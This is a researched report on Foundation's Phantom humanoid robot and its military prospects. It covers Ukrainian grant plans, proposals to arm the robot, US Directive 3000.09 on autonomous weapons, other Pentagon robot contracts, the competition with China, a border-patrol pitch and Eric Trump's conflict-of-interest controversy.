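Foundation's idea has its strongest outside support among Ukrainian officials. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, announced plans at the start of July for a grant competition for humanoid robots. He said in Censor.NET's *Ukraine to fund development of humanoid robots* that the field was developing quickly in China and the United States and that such robots could strengthen the army. The first robots would be simple and later ones more complex. dev.ua reported that the programme would be only for military uses, including helping soldiers hold defensive positions.

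Some coverage linked the plan to Foundation. Euromaidan Press called the MK-1 the only humanoid tested in real combat conditions and wrote that the grant reflected the robot's limitations. Gwara Media's *Ukraine to hold grant competition for developing humanoid robots for Ukrainian military* gave the delivery date as 13 March, the day Ukrainska Pravda published its summary of the TIME article. Brave1 later said that no demonstrations had taken place, so the agency is unlikely to have based its plan on a Phantom trial in Ukraine. Publicly, it has cited global competition and saving soldiers as its reasons.

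The humanoid competition does not appear to have opened by early December, although several outlets wrote that it had. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* says that Brave1 "will also soon announce" competitions worth more than 100 million hryvnias, about $2.4 million. It names five priorities for that money: humanoids, aerial buggies, defences against glide bombs, laser air defence and Ukrainian-made radars.

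An equal split would give humanoids about $480,000. Brave1's ordinary grants go up to 8 million hryvnias, or $192,000, so that sum would pay for two or three projects at most. One grant of the maximum size could instead buy about 17 ground robots at the average marketplace price. Ukraine is spending a little on humanoids and far more on machines that already work, which is sensible if humanoids have even a modest chance of being useful later.

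Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister when the grant plan was announced, is more ambitious. He had left office by the end of July, when he told The New York Times that robots and drones should do the fighting wherever possible. According to NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*, he thought that sensors and automatic gun turrets, which don't need a human shape, could replace much of the infantry at the front.

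On 26 September Fedorov launched the Army of Robots at a technology conference in Lviv. It is a private project, unlike the state's Army of Drones that he started in 2022, as Ukraine's Center for Investigative Journalism explained in *Экс-министр обороны Федоров объявил о запуске «Армии роботов» и ищет инженеров* (2026). He told Livingstone that he wanted a first confirmed battlefield result from a "humanoid-like" robot within six months. Within a year, he wanted robots to carry out the most dangerous parts of an assault with no infantry beside them. He said the first deadline left no time for research and development, so he would start by investing in companies with weapons that troops had already tested.

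Four days later he described a much more modest machine than a robot soldier. He told Forbes Ukraine, in an interview InternetUA relayed in *Прототип робота для війни буде готовий впродовж місяця, але його потрібно здешивити* (2026), that "humanoid-like" was a more accurate term than "humanoid". The robot might reload a machine gun, change sensor batteries or launch drones. On that description, a tracked base with two arms could meet his goal. These tasks are a better use for robot hands than most of Foundation's proposals, because they keep other machines working and the robot could do them from one sheltered spot.

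Price is the other obstacle. Fedorov said that such robots now cost $40,000 to $70,000 and would have to come down to between $10,000 and $20,000, because the army might need tens of thousands of them. Buying 20,000 robots would cost at least $800 million at current prices and at most $400 million at the prices he wants. Foundation's target of less than $20,000 would just meet that requirement, but Open Magazine reports that the company tied that price to a plan to make 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Antipov reported that by November, Foundation was planning on several thousand.

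On 4 December the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported in *Китай впервые представил человекоподобного робота-солдата* (2026) that China had shown its first humanoid robot soldier, which can crawl and grasp objects. Crawling would help with two of Phantom's problems as a scout, since a robot on its belly is harder to see and cannot fall over.

Fedorov's six-month deadline is in late March 2027. He does not appear to have changed it, or to have shown the prototype he expected by about the end of October.

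## Plans to arm the robots and the rules that apply

None of the jobs proposed for Phantom requires it to fire a gun, but Foundation wants it to be able to. eWeek, citing NBC Bay Area, reported that the company was discussing armed robots with officials tied to President Trump in February 2026. In July, Pathak told WIRED, "We have some kinetic things we're exploring", meaning weapons. Pentagon policy would allow an armed Phantom, but if the robot chose its own human targets, senior officials would normally have to approve it before formal development and again before troops used it.

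### From holding guns to firing them

LeBlanc said in February that many people were excited about getting the robots onto the battlefield, but eWeek does not name the officials involved. He called the robots "great weapons" and compared them to a shotgun, which he said is terrifying in a criminal's hands but could be a "godsend" in a sheriff's. Foundation planned to send two unarmed robots to Ukraine that month. The former employee who spoke to Focal News made clear that not all of Foundation's staff were comfortable with the turn to weapons.

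The MK-1 can hold a gun, as it did for TIME's reporter, but its hands are reportedly too weak to fire one. Many pistols need about five pounds of pressure from one finger while the rest of the hand stays still, and the wrist then has to absorb the recoil. Pathak told Corbyn that the next hands would move in far more ways and have wrists that would help the robot fire weapons.

His timetable is unclear. In mid-July he expected to unveil something "in the next couple of months", but Foundation does not appear to have shown a weapon built for Phantom since. He told Euronews that he expected to test armed robots in Ukraine as early as 2027, according to Gizmodo's *The Killer Robots Have an Eric Trump Problem*. Corbyn had reported in June that testing there already included weaponisation. The 2027 date is more believable, since Brave1 denies that there were any demonstrations in Ukraine.

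Pathak also wants software to make some of the decisions. He told Duncan that human involvement could taper off when speed matters, such as when a robot has less than a minute to act and could save lives. A robot guarding a wounded soldier might suddenly face a gunman while the enemy is jamming its radio link, and the soldier could die while the robot waits for permission. That is a serious argument for autonomy when the link is down, but a weaker one when the link works, because an operator already watching through the robot's cameras could decide in a few seconds.

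The company's name alludes to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose first law forbade robots to harm people or, by doing nothing, to let them come to harm. Pathak relies on the second half of that law, but a robot that shoots an attacker breaks the first half. The robot must also identify the attacker correctly.

### No known contract for a weapon

No known contract held by Foundation or its partners pays for arming a robot. The closest reported work is "weapons handling", which eWeek listed among the tasks under study, but Gizmodo reported that the deals were not for lethal uses. The public entries for SupplyBot, Boardwalk's gripping software and IHMC's Squadbot do not mention weapons. Nobody has reported the purpose of Boardwalk's Air Force award or of the three contracts that came through IHMC, so one of them could conceivably involve a weapon. However, Foundation is keen to talk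 about armed robots, so it would probably have mentioned such work.

"Weapons handling" could mean carrying a crate of rifles, checking a machine gun, or firing a mortar by dropping a shell into it. Assembly Magazine reported in December 2025 that Phantom could carry 44 pounds, including "lethal weaponry," which is also ambiguous because a rifle can be either cargo or the robot's own weapon.

Duncan's Washington Post article, which reported Foundation's claim to a single $24 million contract, dates from July. It places Trump's June memorandum on military AI in the previous month, and the version dated 21 August is a reprint. Foundation was therefore claiming one contract at about the time it described five to WIRED.

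### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It binds the Department of Defense and the armed forces, not companies, so Foundation could build an armed robot with its own money without approval under the directive. It would normally need an export licence to send one to Ukraine.

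The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that meets this definition is autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, although its software may track them, rank them or decide when to fire. The way a robot walks does not affect its classification, and the directive does not cover unarmed robots.

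An operator can also select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as a certain formation of enemy tanks rather than every tank of a certain model. By the same logic, a robot ordered to shoot the three soldiers behind a wall would be semi-autonomous, but one ordered to shoot any enemy soldier in the building would be autonomous.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define that phrase, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping it from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

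The phrase allows a commander to exercise judgment in advance by deciding where to use the weapon, for how long and against what, so a person need not approve every shot. The directive's more specific requirements support this approach. The military must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask an operator. Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing and switch its functions on and off.

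Every weapon under the directive needs a legal review. Most autonomous weapons also need two senior approvals, one before formal development and one before the weapon enters operational use. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

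The main exemptions are for supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and for non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, used against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for any weapon if there is an urgent military need.

The two senior approvals come fairly late. Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, and tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding. A small research contract could therefore pay for an early prototype of an autonomous armed robot before either approval was due.

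### Three armed robots under the rule

A Phantom is not an autonomous weapon if a soldier in a dugout steers it, sees a target through its cameras, and aims and fires its rifle. The robot may balance and walk by itself, but a person chose the target. If software steadies the aim or tracks the target, the robot is semi-autonomous and still does not need senior approval. It would need approval if it also had a mode that let it pick targets itself, perhaps for when the enemy jams the radio, even if troops rarely used that mode.

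Suppose a crew aims a mortar at a trench and a Phantom loads the shells. Because dropping in a shell also fires it, the robot controls when each shot is fired. Software may control the timing of fire in a semi-autonomous weapon as long as a person selects the target, so this robot would not need senior approval either. The crew would still need a dependable way to stop it, because a shell loaded several minutes late could land after friendly troops have moved forward. In July, the MK-1 failed to load a mortar within 15 minutes.

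The last robot guards a cellar and is set to shoot any armed intruder. It is an autonomous weapon because it identifies armed intruders itself and then fires. None of the exemptions applies because the targets are people. Before formal development, the three officials would have to confirm, among other things, that the design accounts for the risk to people who are not targets. In a cellar, those might include a civilian holding a tool or a soldier trying to surrender. Nobody has reported a test in which Phantom had to tell such people from attackers.

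Pathak's idea of tapering human involvement suggests a gradual change, but the directive classifies a weapon as autonomous once it can select targets on its own. If Foundation updated a remotely operated robot's software to let it choose whom to shoot, the military would have to treat it as a new autonomous weapon and put it through both reviews.

### The revision ordered in June

The Pentagon did not replace the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

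The update's effects are hard to predict. Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI* (2026), thought the update could radically alter the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the administration's June orders on AI as a more cautious turn. The memorandum supports both readings, because it calls on the Pentagon to keep up with rapidly improving AI and also to adopt systems that respect the chain of command. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that nobody could agree on what the central term, "autonomous weapons", means and that the definitions needed an update.

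Congress may write some of the rules into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record the data and logic a weapon used to select targets, and keep a database of failures and near misses. If the robot in the cellar shot someone, those records could help investigators work out why. The bill would also give the Pentagon's testing office a large role in checking such weapons, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

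The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of autonomous systems. The committee rejected stricter limits proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat. She said the Pentagon was moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", with possibly catastrophic consequences.

### Whether robots should choose whom to shoot

Pathak's main argument is that America's rivals will not hold back from arming robots. He told Duncan that neither China nor Russia thinks robots should go unarmed. LeBlanc likewise told NBC Bay Area that "there's no moral debate going on in China" about using robots in combat. David DeCosse, who studies the ethics of war at Santa Clara University, replied that Americans should not want to join "a race to the bottom".

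The threat from rivals is a better argument for arming robots than for letting them choose targets, because a remotely operated robot can also shoot back. But Pathak's larger plan probably depends on autonomy. He told Corbyn that he imagined hundreds of thousands of humanoids as a ground force. By his factory estimate of three operators for each robot working around the clock, 200,000 robots would need 600,000 operators, more people than the active-duty US Army has.

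Other robot makers have taken the opposite position. In 2022, six companies led by Boston Dynamics promised in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, warning of "new risks of harm and serious ethical issues". One of the six was the Chinese company Unitree, so the reluctance extends beyond Western companies. The pledge is voluntary and does not bind the Chinese army, which could buy a robot and arm it. It also does not rule out military work. Agility Robotics signed it, and its robot Digit is part of the Air Force's project with Asylon. LeBlanc sees the other companies' reluctance as a business opportunity that has given Foundation "a clear path to deliver".

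Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that software could kill fewer people by mistake. At UN talks this year, American officials said that AI could make force "more precise and accurate" and that human judgment in war was often flawed. Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons* cites a roboticist who thinks robots would be more discriminating than frightened soldiers. This could be true, since a robot can wait until someone shoots at it without risking a soldier's life.

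Ryan Gariepy, a Canadian engineer who founded Clearpath Robotics in 2009, thinks the technology is not ready. "They fail in unexpected ways," he said of AI systems, and he asks people whether they would let a robot handle all their email. In 2014 Clearpath was the first company in the industry to join an international campaign against autonomous weapons. Anthropic took a similar position in 2026, when it told the Pentagon that its AI model Claude was not yet reliable enough for life-and-death decisions. The robotics pioneer Rodney Brooks estimated in WIRED's article, as translated by ИноСМИ, that teaching humanoids to work in difficult, unfamiliar places would take more than ten years.

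Pathak told Euronews that nobody would choose humanoids to "wreak havoc". According to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, he also said that AI systems that rewrite their own orders and copy themselves were still several technical steps away. Neither statement addresses Gariepy's concern about ordinary software errors, which could cause a robot to shoot the wrong person without rebelling.

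Michael Horowitz, a defence official under President Biden, argues that people remain responsible even when a weapon picks the target, because a commander has already decided to use force and has legal clearance before switching it on. He told Duncan that the last moment at which a person is responsible may move, but that under Pentagon policy the responsibility never disappears. DeCosse thinks handing the decision to a robot diminishes responsibility in practice.

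Horowitz is right about the policy, which makes those who authorise or operate a weapon responsible for using it with care. But it would be hard to blame a commander for a mistake that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Horowitz also points out that the military already relies on highly automated weapons. One example is the Close-In Weapon System, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles. That is a much easier case than the cellar, because a missile speeding towards a warship is hard to mistake for a civilian.

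UN Secretary-General António Guterres objects on moral grounds, so better software would not satisfy him. In July he said that machines taking lives "without human control and judgment" were morally repugnant and "must be banned by international law", Common Dreams reported. Governments have debated a treaty at the UN for more than a decade. On 25 August, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a mix of bans and restrictions rather than a blanket ban, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. They warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target people. The robot in the cellar would cross that line, but the remotely operated rifle and the mortar loader would not as long as people kept choosing the targets.

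## The Pentagon's wider interest in humanoid and legged robots

The Pentagon funded humanoid robots long before Foundation existed, and the armed forces still run several small projects. Each known award for humanoids in 2025 and 2026 committed about $2 million or less, so a single $24 million contract would have been unusually large. Self-driving vehicles receive considerably more funding than humanoids.

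### From the DARPA Robotics Challenge to the Army's competition

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran its Robotics Challenge from 2012 to 2015 to develop robots that could work in damaged buildings designed for people, a need shown by the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. At the finals in California, 23 teams each had an hour to make a robot drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, get past rubble and climb stairs. People guided the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately disrupted, and many of the robots fell. The winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition came second with Atlas, a humanoid built by Boston Dynamics.

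Ten years later, the Army opened a much smaller competition, xTechHumanoid, to find prototypes of "militarized humanoids" that could work alongside soldiers (Hepburn, 2025, *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*). The intended jobs included reconnaissance, bomb disposal and logistics, as *Army xTechHumanoid Competition Highlights Aptima’s Fully Autonomous Robot Mobility Research* (2026) reported. The Army offered up to $490,000 in prizes, with $25,000 for each of ten finalists and up to $75,000 more for a winning robot. Winners could also compete for follow-on contracts from a pool of up to $1.25 million.

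The Army received 103 proposals, and nine of the ten finalists demonstrated their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, in September 2026. Only one of the five winners, IHMC, had built a complete robot, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). Its robot, Alex, has 29 joints, protection against bullets or fragments, and software that combines AI with human control. According to InternetUA, the other winners were ACEs Group and Hydroplane, which make power systems; RAS Labs, which makes touch sensors for robot fingertips; and Velocity Explorations, which turns commanders' intentions into instructions for robots.

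The Army ended up with fewer robots and more components than in its original plan, which allowed for two complete robots and three components. The choice of two power systems is relevant to Phantom, because short running time is one of its main faults. Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reported that the military would use the results to work on the power limits that could hold back humanoids in the field.

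Foundation was not among the winners, but that is poor evidence about either its contract or its robots, because it may not have entered. The rules also excluded firms already under a government contract for related work, which could have ruled out a company with a $24 million contract to test humanoids. However, IHMC won even though it had signed the Navy's Squadbot contract about six weeks before entries closed, so the Army must have read that rule narrowly.

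The Air Force plans a more practical use: inspecting aircraft at Robins, a large maintenance depot in Georgia, where a general visual inspection of a C-130 transport or an F-15 fighter can take days. Asylon's drones already photograph the upper surfaces, and its robot dogs inspect the undersides. Nexithon Technologies reported that the July 2026 contract for that work was worth $2.34 million. Under the new $2 million award, Asylon is to add Agility's humanoid Digit, which could open a panel or hand a part to a technician. The goals are to have one person supervise five or more robots and to cut inspection time by up to 50%.

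Nexithon argues that the Air Force is really buying the software that assigns jobs to robots. That seems right, since the solicitation concerns fleet management and does not commit the Air Force to buying any Digit robots. The companies have not announced which tasks Digit will perform or when it will start, but a depot, like an armoury, is a sensible place to try a humanoid.

### Robot dogs in military trials

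Four-legged robots have a longer record with the American military. In 2010 DARPA gave Boston Dynamics a $32 million contract to build the LS3, a walking robot that could carry 400 pounds of a squad's equipment over rough ground, about nine times the MK-1's usual payload. The Marines took it on exercises but gave up on it in 2015, mainly because its loud engine would have revealed their position. A large research contract is therefore not a reliable sign that the military will buy the finished robot.

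Newer robot dogs are smaller, electric and much quieter. Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, has supplied them to guard Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. In 2024, Army photographs showed one with a turret-mounted rifle at a range in Saudi Arabia, where troops were testing defences against drones. Ghost also supplies American special forces, according to *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). In April, Semafor reported that the military was testing quadrupeds for reconnaissance.

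Other countries have gone further with armed robots. *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026) reported that in November 2026, El Salvador's president shared a video of a robot dog firing a gun alongside Salvadoran soldiers during raids in Haiti. Because a government released the video, it may leave out failures. No comparable footage of Phantom is known.

Robot dogs are easier to deploy than humanoids because they can keep three feet on the ground while moving the fourth, and their low bodies do not have far to fall. They lack the hands that make humanoids attractive, though some models can carry an arm.

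### Scout AI and vehicles that drive themselves

Semafor named Scout AI beside Foundation as one of the startups "trying to build robot armies with the Pentagon". Foundation builds a robot, while Scout writes software called Fury to control other companies' vehicles and drones. Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded Scout in August 2024. It came out of secrecy the next year with $15 million from investors and two Pentagon contracts, according to van der Hoeven in *Scout AI Lands 2 DoD Contracts and Unveils Fury Defense Robot*. Scout's closest known link to humanoids is Adcock's seat on the board of Figure AI, which makes them.

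Fury is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into commands for a machine's movements. In a demonstration that Scout AI (2026) publicised in February, a commander stated a goal and the software coordinated one ground vehicle and several drones. The company said nobody had scripted the demonstration or operated the machines by hand, but it chose what to release, as Foundation did with its mortar video.

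The public record of Scout's work for the Army is much firmer than that of Foundation's $24 million. In August 2025 the Army signed agreements totaling about $15.5 million with Scout, Forterra and Overland AI (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Each company was to fit its software to the Army's light infantry vehicles and deliver prototypes for soldiers to assess in May 2026. Spending databases can miss "other transaction" agreements like these, but the Army published the suppliers' names, the total and the purpose on its website.

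Scout AI (2025) gave no value for its 16 months of work, which run until about the end of December 2026, but said the Army might afterwards buy up to $150 million worth of units. That is nearly ten times the $15.5 million total for all three agreements, of which an equal share for Scout would have been about $5.2 million. Scout made clear that the larger sum was only a possibility, but a headline writer could easily have turned it into a "$150 million Army deal".

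Scout has since raised another $100 million, according to Intelligence Community News. That is almost five times Foundation's reported total funding. Investors in military robots are evidently willing to fund software that can run on many machines, without waiting for a working humanoid.

The Marine Corps has moved from prototypes to production of autonomous ground vehicles. In June 2026 it signed its first production contract, worth nearly $20 million, for vehicles to be used in air defence (Williams, 2026, *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production*). *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) described the vehicles as fully autonomous. The supplier appears to be Overland AI.

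### The scale of $24 million

| Supplier | Robot type | Military customer | Amount | Date | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Four-legged load carrier (LS3) | DARPA, with the Marine Corps | $32 million | 2010 | Research, then trial |
| Boardwalk | Humanoids and related software | Army and Air Force, plus NASA | $3.22 million for four contracts | From 2020 | Research |
| IHMC | Humanoid (Squadbot) | Navy | $1.26 million obligated; ceiling of $24.8 million | August 2025 | Research |
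| Scout AI, Forterra and Overland AI | Self-driving infantry vehicles | Army | About $15.5 million together | August 2025 | Prototype trial |
| IHMC and four other winners | Humanoid and components | Army | Prizes of up to $490,000, shared with other finalists | September 2026 | Competition |
| Overland AI, apparently | Autonomous ground vehicles | Marine Corps | Nearly $20 million | June 2026 | Purchase |
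| Asylon | Drones and robot dogs | Air Force | $2.34 million | July 2026 | In use for inspections |
| Asylon, with Agility | Mixed fleet including a humanoid | Air Force | $2.0 million | December 2026 | Prototype |
| Ghost Robotics | Robot dogs | Special forces | Unknown | By 2026 | Purchase |
| Foundation, as reported | Humanoid | The Pentagon | $24 million | Spring 2026 | No matching record |

A $24 million contract for Phantom would be worth 12 times the Air Force's award for adding Digit to its fleet. It would also exceed the Marine Corps' first production order for autonomous vehicles, even though the press described Foundation's contract as being for testing or research. Specialist defence reporters covered the Marines' smaller contract within about a day, so it would be odd if the Pentagon gave its largest known humanoid award of this period to a startup and the news came from a business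 programme.

Boardwalk's $3.22 million looks normal compared with these other awards. It is a little more than the Air Force is paying Asylon for either project, and less than each company would get if the money in the Army's vehicle agreements were split equally. It is arguably a respectable amount of research money for a small firm.

Both figures are tiny compared with the Pentagon's planned spending on uncrewed systems. For the 2026 fiscal year, the department asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, mostly for aircraft, with about $210 million for ground vehicles. The reported $24 million would equal less than 0.2% of the whole request and about 11% of the part for ground vehicles. Boardwalk's contracts would equal 0.02% and 1.5%. These percentages give only a sense of scale, because actual spending may differ from the request and research contracts may come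 from other parts of the budget.

The military coordinates its humanoid projects to some extent. In December 2023 it set up the Humanoid Community of Collaboration, a joint group meant to develop humanoids and bring them into use across the services. The group worked with the Army on the xTechHumanoid competition, which Hepburn wrote would help shape future Pentagon investment, training and organisation. TechSpot quoted Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, as saying that humanoids were "part of a broader autonomy push".

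But the money goes to separate small projects with different aims. The Air Force wants faster aircraft inspections, the Navy is paying for a robot that can work outdoors in cities, and the Army is surveying the industry. None of the known awards commits a service to buying humanoids in large numbers. A shared group that compares results is a reasonable way to explore an immature technology, and it is much less than a programme to build robot soldiers.

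The push for wheeled and tracked robots is further along. In *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, Harper (2026) reported plans for GroundBreaker 1, a joint demonstration in North Dakota in mid-October. By November, the Pentagon was starting to expand its use of ground robots as Ukraine had, according to *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026). Many American models are more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys, Croxton noted, and a humanoid would be more complicated still.

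### The argument from China

Foundation's founders and Eric Trump have presented the robots as part of a race with China, which is ahead in manufacturing. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to a Bank of America estimate cited in *From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026). MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, put the country's production that year at 12,870. Unitree alone sold more than 5,500 humanoids and 18,000 robot dogs, Martina reported. Foundation has mentioned having about ten robots in service.

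China's industry ministry expects production of humanoids to exceed 100,000 in 2026. That may be too optimistic, because makers worldwide would ship only about 65,000 a year at the rate Counterpoint Research estimated for the third quarter. Even so, China would be making far more humanoids than the United States.

American military research helped create this lead. The Army Research Laboratory and other military programmes paid universities to study how four-legged robots move, and the researchers published their findings. Ben Katz, who helped develop the Mini Cheetah robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Martina that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series matched the Mini Cheetah's almost "to the millimeter". Unitree did nothing underhanded. It launched the Go2 in 2023 for $1,600. Gavin Kenneally, who worked on the same military-funded research, founded Ghost Robotics,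 which makes tougher robots than Unitree but far fewer of them and at a much higher cost.

This history suggests that a research contract may not be enough to keep America ahead. The United States had already paid for the research but lacked a company that could make the robots cheaply in large numbers. A $24 million contract to test Phantom would do little to change that.

China's armed forces are interested in humanoids too. Baptista reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other records for Reuters and found that military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements. In an August 2025 study, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology modelled two assault teams that shared six robots and cleared a building room by room with human troops. The robots could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles. The researchers thought suitable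 equipment could be available in five to ten years, but did not specify the weapons or how the robots would deal with civilians.

Footage from early December 2026 showed a humanoid made by the state-backed arms maker Norinco crawling under barbed wire and dropping a mock explosive charge, a job close to the breaching role proposed for Phantom. Sruti (2026), in *Robot Soldiers In The Making?*, described it as a robot for reconnaissance, combat engineering and hazardous work. Nobody has reported how many Norinco built or whether a person was steering the one shown, so the footage deserves the same caution as Foundation's own videos.

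Reuters found no evidence that any operational Chinese unit had an armed humanoid. Most of the robots China made in 2025 went to research laboratories, warehouses and factories, and MERICS found that they were far from fully autonomous. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that humanoids might become useful in buildings, tunnels and ships. Chou thought robots with wheels, tracks or four legs would usually be cheaper and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple scouting and supply work.

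American officials have acted on a different concern, spying. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids, as AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reported, and Beijing accused the United States of protectionism. The Trump administration said that outsiders could hack the robots and that the robots' detailed maps of buildings would be valuable to foreign intelligence services. The ban is not evidence of military value, because a robot that can spy in an office may still be useless in combat. It also shields American makers, including Foundation, from cheaper competitors.

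In 2024, members of Congress asked the military to examine the threat from China's rifle-carrying robot dogs, according to *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024). In June 2026, the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use, though Chinese state television has shown an armed one on an exercise with troops.

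The best argument for American spending on humanoids is that it is insurance. If the robots become useful in war, Chinese factories could produce them in numbers that American companies could not match for years, as happened with small drones. A Chinese developer told CBS News in *Humanoid robot soldiers likely only 5-10 years away* (2026) that humanoids could be useful in war within a decade. Developers tend to be optimistic about their own products, but the military researchers gave the same estimate. Spending a few million dollars a year on research, and making some effort to build up American suppliers of motors and batteries, would be a cheap precaution.

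That argument is not a reason to choose Foundation over IHMC or Agility, or to put today's robots into combat. China may also be spending money on a machine that turns out to be worse than a tracked robot. Copying China makes sense only if its approach works, and neither country has shown that a humanoid does a soldier's job better than the alternatives.

### The pitch for the southern border

In August 2026 Pathak proposed that the government also use Phantom to patrol the border with Mexico. He told Fox News Digital that the robots could cross rough ground, map their surroundings, distinguish people from obstacles and alert human officers to possible crossings. He also suggested using them to search tunnels. "Tomorrow I think we could do a pilot," he said, according to *Humanoid robots pitched to DHS for southern border surveillance*. He added that Foundation would be willing to arm the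 robots if the government asked, though a person would decide what to do after each alert.

The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had no "non-contractual agreements, pilots, or active prime contracts" with the company. That rules out a trial already under way, but not a subcontract or the demonstration that Foundation says it gave officials. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) nevertheless reported that the government was looking for companies to fulfil a contract for humanoids. But the Fox report describes the company seeking a customer, and the department did not say that it wanted humanoids.

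The department announced in 2022 that it had been testing Ghost Robotics' robot dogs at the border, so it already has a legged robot to compare Phantom with. Pathak argued to Fox News Digital that if towers and drones could do the whole job, the government would no longer need people there. But officers also question people, detain them and give first aid, and Pathak was not proposing that Phantom do any of this. A robot that only detects and reports would mostly repeat the work of a camera tower.

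He also wanted the robots to watch "24/7". Even with the four to six hours of battery life promised for the MK-2, each post would need four to six full charges a day and a second robot to take over during charging. The current model is not waterproof either. There is a stronger case for using the robots in tunnels, which towers cannot monitor and where flying drones have little room to manoeuvre. But many smuggling tunnels are too low for a person to stand up in, so a small tracked robot or a robot dog would fit more easily than a humanoid nearly six feet tall.

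## Eric Trump's role and the conflict-of-interest charge

Eric Trump, the president's second son, had invested in Foundation and by early March 2026 was also its chief strategy adviser. The company was trying to sell robots to his father's government. Democrats in Congress accused the family of corruption after he promoted the $24 million contract on television. Nobody has published evidence that he influenced an award, and every military contract linked to Foundation with a known start date began before his appointment.

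### The investment and the post

Eric Trump appears to have become an adviser by March 2026, when TIME called him an investor and newly appointed adviser, according to The Deep Dive's *Corruption In Plain Sight*. It is less clear when he invested. According to The Next Web, a Foundation spokesperson told CNBC that he had invested before becoming an adviser but gave no date or sum.

Eric Trump invests in defence technology through American Ventures, the venture capital arm of the investment bank Dominari Holdings, which has its offices in Trump Tower. This comes from *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. If American Ventures holds the Foundation shares in a fund, Trump's gain from a contract would depend on both his stake in the fund and the fund's stake in the company.

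Foundation does not appear to have disclosed the size of Eric Trump's stake or whether it pays him. Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, called the company Trump's "employer" in a May 2026 letter but cited no salary (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Startups often give advisers shares instead of wages. If Foundation did so, Trump's compensation would depend even more on the company's success.

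His duties are also vague. His only known work for Foundation is publicity, mainly the Fox Business interview in April. Garcia's letter quotes him as saying he was "coming from hospitality". The Washington Post, in a passage quoted by FlowingData, wrote that neither he nor his brother Donald Trump Jr. had notable experience in defence technology before they began investing in it. This raises the question of what Foundation wanted from him. It may have wanted help winning contracts, but a famous name also attracts investors and television interviews.

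In August, Trump Organization spokesperson Kimberly Benza told the Post that both brothers were "passive, minority investors" who took no part in their companies' strategic decisions or "any activities". That is hard to believe of Eric Trump at Foundation, since he is its chief strategy adviser and promotes it on television. Benza was talking about a whole group of companies, and her description may fit most of them better than it fits Foundation.

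### Warren's charge and the requests for an investigation

After the Fox Business interview, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called the deal "corruption in plain sight" and asked whether the Pentagon was "just a cash machine for Trump's kids now". Senator Adam Schiff of California made a similar accusation on 25 April, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *War of Aggression on Iran* (2026), a repost of a news summary.

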